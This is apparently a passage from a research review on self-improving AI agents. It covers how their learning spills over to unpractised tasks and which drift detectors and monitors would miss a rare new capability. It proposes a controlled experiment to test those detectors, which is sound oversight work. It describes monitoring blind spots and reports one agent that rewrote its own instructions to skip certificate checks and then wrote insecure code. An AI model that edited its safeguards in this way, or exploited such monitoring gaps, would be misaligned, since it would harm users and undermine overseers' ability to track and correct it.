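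Yu and colleagues explain the losses with a calculation. Suppose the agent is already so well tuned to its earlier tasks that no small change would improve them. An update of size η towards a new task then increases the average loss on the earlier tasks by about

(η²/2) · gᵀHg

where *g* is the gradient of the new task's loss (the agent moves against it), and *H* describes how steeply the earlier tasks' loss rises in each direction. This quantity can be zero but never negative, so learning the new task can harm the earlier ones or leave them alone, but can't help them. The new task's own loss falls by about η|g|² in the same approximation. Halving the update therefore halves the gain but cuts the side effect to a quarter. On this account, a modest new skill would barely register in the scores for work the system already does well.

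The result depends on the starting point, because an assistant that still has room to improve at its everyday work could do so while learning something else. The calculation also fits changes to weights better than changes to notes, since an agent can't adjust notes by arbitrarily small amounts.

Yu and colleagues retested their agents only on the kinds of task the agents had practised, so the results show what happens to old abilities but not whether new ones appear in areas the agents hadn't practised.

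### How much identical agents diverge

In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (August 2026), Ye, Li and colleagues tested two memory methods on web browser tasks. Agent Workflow Memory saves step-by-step procedures from successful attempts. ReasoningBank saves more general lessons from successes and failures and retrieves the most relevant ones for each new task. The researchers ran each method three times with the tasks in the benchmark's usual order and three times in each of two shuffled orders, mostly with GPT-5-mini.

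On WebArena's 812 tasks, the agent succeeded 54.8% of the time without memory. ReasoningBank raised this to 56.3% in the usual task order, not a statistically significant gain, and lowered it to 49.8% and 50.7% in two shuffled orders. The usual order starts with easier tasks, which apparently helps the agent save useful lessons early, but real users don't send requests in order of difficulty.

The overall rise of 1.5 points conceals much larger changes in both directions:

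| Tasks | Without memory | With ReasoningBank, usual order |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 45.8% | 52.8% |
| GitLab (software projects) | 53.9% | 59.3% |
| Reddit | 69.5% | 71.1% |
| Shop administration | 62.6% | 60.6% |
| Maps | 53.2% | 48.6% |
| Tasks across several sites | 34.0% | 27.8% |

An operator who tracked only map tasks would conclude that the agent had declined, while it was getting better at shopping tasks. Each figure is an average of three runs, which varied a good deal. On the GitLab tasks, the best and worst runs without memory were 4.4 points apart. With ReasoningBank the gap was 7.8 points, and on the 48 tasks that span several sites it was 10.4.

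Some of the variation in results comes from the ordinary randomness of language models, which averages out over many requests. But an agent with a memory builds on its early luck, because whether it happens to solve a task affects what it saves and later retrieves. More traffic doesn't remove this variation, since each deployed copy has only one history. A change of 0.05 points from a rare skill would be undetectable against it.

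Ye and colleagues also found that an agent picked up an unplanned technique. When the map website failed to load, the agent fell back on the haversine formula, which gives the straight-line distance between two points on a globe. This occasionally produced a correct answer, so the agent saved the technique and used it more and more, while its score on map tasks fell. The base model presumably knew the formula already, so this is better described as a new habit than a new ability.

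Like Yu and colleagues, Ye and colleagues tested only tasks in the learning stream. They scored each task when the agent reached it, so the results would not have shown a skill that none of those tasks required.

### Testing tasks the agent has not practised

*Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, October 2026), a study by researchers at Google DeepMind and Mila, tested an agent on kinds of task it had yet to practise. The researchers gave an agent based on Gemini 3.6 Flash blocks of 50 tasks, one kind at a time. After each block, they froze the agent and tested it on held-out tasks of every kind. The agent learned by one of three methods. ReasoningBank retrieves the most similar saved lesson, GEPA rewrites a shared section of the prompt, and Meta-Harness can edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the code that runs the agent.

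The table covers three of the study's streams, after the first block. Each cell gives the change in success rate, in percentage points, first for the kind of task the agent had just practised and then for the kind it would practise next. The second number is approximate because it is calculated from rounded averages.

| Practised | Not yet practised | ReasoningBank | GEPA | Meta-Harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
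| Queries to a motor-racing database | Queries to a programming-forum database | +1.5, +0.9 | +7.5, −1.5 | −4.5, +3.5 |
| Tool requests with details missing | Tool requests with all details | +12.5, −1.5 | +15.5, +1.3 | +9.5, −1.0 |
| Simulated science experiments | Tool requests with all details | +1.9, −1.2 | +4.7, −5.5 | +8.9, −1.5 |

The practised tasks improved in eight of the nine cases, and in six of those eight the other tasks got slightly worse. Differences of a point or two could be noise, since most of the tests used 50 tasks, run eight times each. Still, these results don't show the strong positive correlation found between models. The second row is the most informative, because both kinds of request use the same tools, yet GEPA gained 15.5 points on one and only 1.3 on the other, about 8% as much. If the operator had been monitoring the kind that gained 1.3 points, a mirrored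 test with a five-point tolerance would have missed the 15.5-point gain.

In one experiment, however, the Meta-Harness agent practised science experiments and then tool requests, and afterwards scored on average about six points higher than at the start on database questions it had never practised. Meta-Harness can change the agent's own code, so it may have found an improvement that helps with any task. Later practice on the database questions did not add to this gain, and the agent finished only 2.5 points above its starting level on them.

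Chen and colleagues attribute the direction of spill-over to how each method stores what it learns. A rule in a shared prompt applies to every task, so a rule written for one kind of request can interfere with another. Retrieval keeps lessons more separate but sometimes returns a lesson from the wrong kind of task. Skill files, which load only when a task needs them, should affect other work even less.

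### Gains that appear somewhere else

Other studies from 2026 find that practice can help with unpractised tasks, but not always the ones an operator would check. *RecurSciBench* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, November 2026) let four agent systems learn from scientific data tasks under six conditions each, then compared their initial and final states on 20 separate modelling tasks. Half of the 24 final states performed worse overall than the initial state. A system could also improve on average while getting worse on most tasks. For example, if performance fell by 5% on 12 of the 20 tasks and rose by 20% on the other 8, the average would still rise by 5%.

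Xu and colleagues also report that experience from one scientific domain sometimes improved results in other domains without measurably improving them in the original domain. In such cases, an operator who tracked only the domain where the agent was working would see no progress.

*GDPevo* (2026) found something similar with business software. After practising five tasks in customer relationship management and reflecting on the results, an agent improved by 2.6 points on new tasks in that field and by 5.9 points in finance. Practice in enterprise resource planning (software for purchasing, stock and accounts) raised scores in finance almost as much as in its own field, by 6.5 points against 6.6. These numbers are rough because each field had only five test tasks.

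Transfer was also positive in *Yunjue Agent Tech Report* (2026), where an agent writes its own software tools. Tools it made while answering a broad set of 2,500 questions raised its score on a separate science benchmark from 76.5 to 80.2, and it needed no new tools there. *Predict Before You Modify* (2026) transfers a component that predicts which changes will improve an agent. The component's experience with paper reviews and robotics raised its accuracy on grading mathematics by 4 points compared with an untrained version. Both papers introduce a new system, which is a reason to present transfer that works. *EvoAgentBench* (2026), which compares existing methods, calls automatic ones "brittle" because their gains vary from one setting to another, even though its held-out tasks were chosen to need abilities related to those in training.

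An agent's habits may spread to other tasks more readily than its skills. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026), describes an experiment by Roesner and Kohno in which an agent could rewrite its own instructions. Some of its practice tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which browsers normally distrust. The agent added a standing instruction to skip certificate checks, and its successors wrote insecure code for harmless, unrelated tasks, even after further practice on clean tasks. A monitor that checks only whether code works would probably have missed this.

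These experiments suggest that what an agent learns affects its performance on tasks it has not practised, but the effect is usually small and can be positive or negative. Most used agents with fixed weights, and the weight-update experiments by Yu and colleagues used small models and tested only practised subjects. A large model that keeps training on its users' feedback, like Cursor's Composer, could show much larger effects on unpractised tasks.

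### The missing head-to-head experiment

None of these studies ran a drift detector on the agents whose abilities it had measured. Oda and, separately, Cerqueira and colleagues compared detectors on data into which they had inserted changes, and no system in their comparisons gained a capability of its own. The translation test by Richter and colleagues came closer, but it scored the same task that had improved.

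A direct experiment would hold the traffic fixed, teach a system one skill, and see which detectors notice:

1. Make three copies of the same agent. One practises a single skill through the product's normal learning mechanism, such as saved notes. Another gets the same amount of practice on tasks it can already do, so that its memory also changes. The third stays frozen.
2. Suspend learning and give all three copies direct tests of the taught skill, and of several abilities that none of them practised.
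3. Send every copy the same requests, in which the taught skill makes up 0.1% of the traffic, and run each detector on the results.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with new random seeds and task orders, as Ye and colleagues recommend, and with larger shares of traffic and larger gains.

The copy that practised familiar tasks is a control for changes that don't involve a new skill. If a detector raises an alarm as often for that copy as for the one with the new skill, its alarms are not evidence of a capability gain. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* uses a similar design to study forgetting. Its agent learns one family of tasks, then works through three episodes from unrelated families, and researchers test it on the original family before and after those episodes. To study detectors, researchers could monitor the original family and use the unrelated episodes as the source of the hidden skill.

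The evidence so far supports some predictions for the copy that learned the skill:

| Method | Expected result when the skill makes up 0.1% of traffic |
|---|---|
| PSI or embedding drift on requests | Only false alarms, because the requests are the same for every copy |
| DDM or a one-sided risk test | No alarm unless practice has damaged ordinary work |
| Mirrored test with a one-point tolerance | No alarm unless about 2% of a 50-point gain spills over |
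| Average thresholded confidence | Uncertain, since confidence can move without accuracy |
| Comparing answers on fixed prompts | Likely alarm if learning changed the weights or a shared prompt, and probably none if the skill sits in a file that the prompts don't call for |
| Direct test of the skill | Detects the gain |

The result in the fixed-prompts row is the hardest to predict and probably the most useful to test, because that method might detect a gain without anyone naming the skill in advance. The experiment would also measure spill-over itself, so even if the mirrored test failed in the first trial, the results would show whether it could work for a given kind of learning.

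Holding traffic fixed is artificial, because users may bring new requests once they notice an improvement. Researchers should still start with fixed traffic, because it isolates what the detectors can pick up from the system alone. They could later add simulated users who react to the agent's answers, as in the sandbox of Pacchiardi and colleagues.

The cost would be modest because researchers could make one skill rare without sending the agent hundreds of thousands of requests. Once learning is off, they can run each task several times and draw simulated traffic from the recorded results in any proportions. Ye and colleagues paid about $25 to run GPT-5-mini once through all 812 WebArena tasks, so ten runs with each of three copies would cost roughly $750 on a benchmark that size, plus the cost of the practice and the direct tests.
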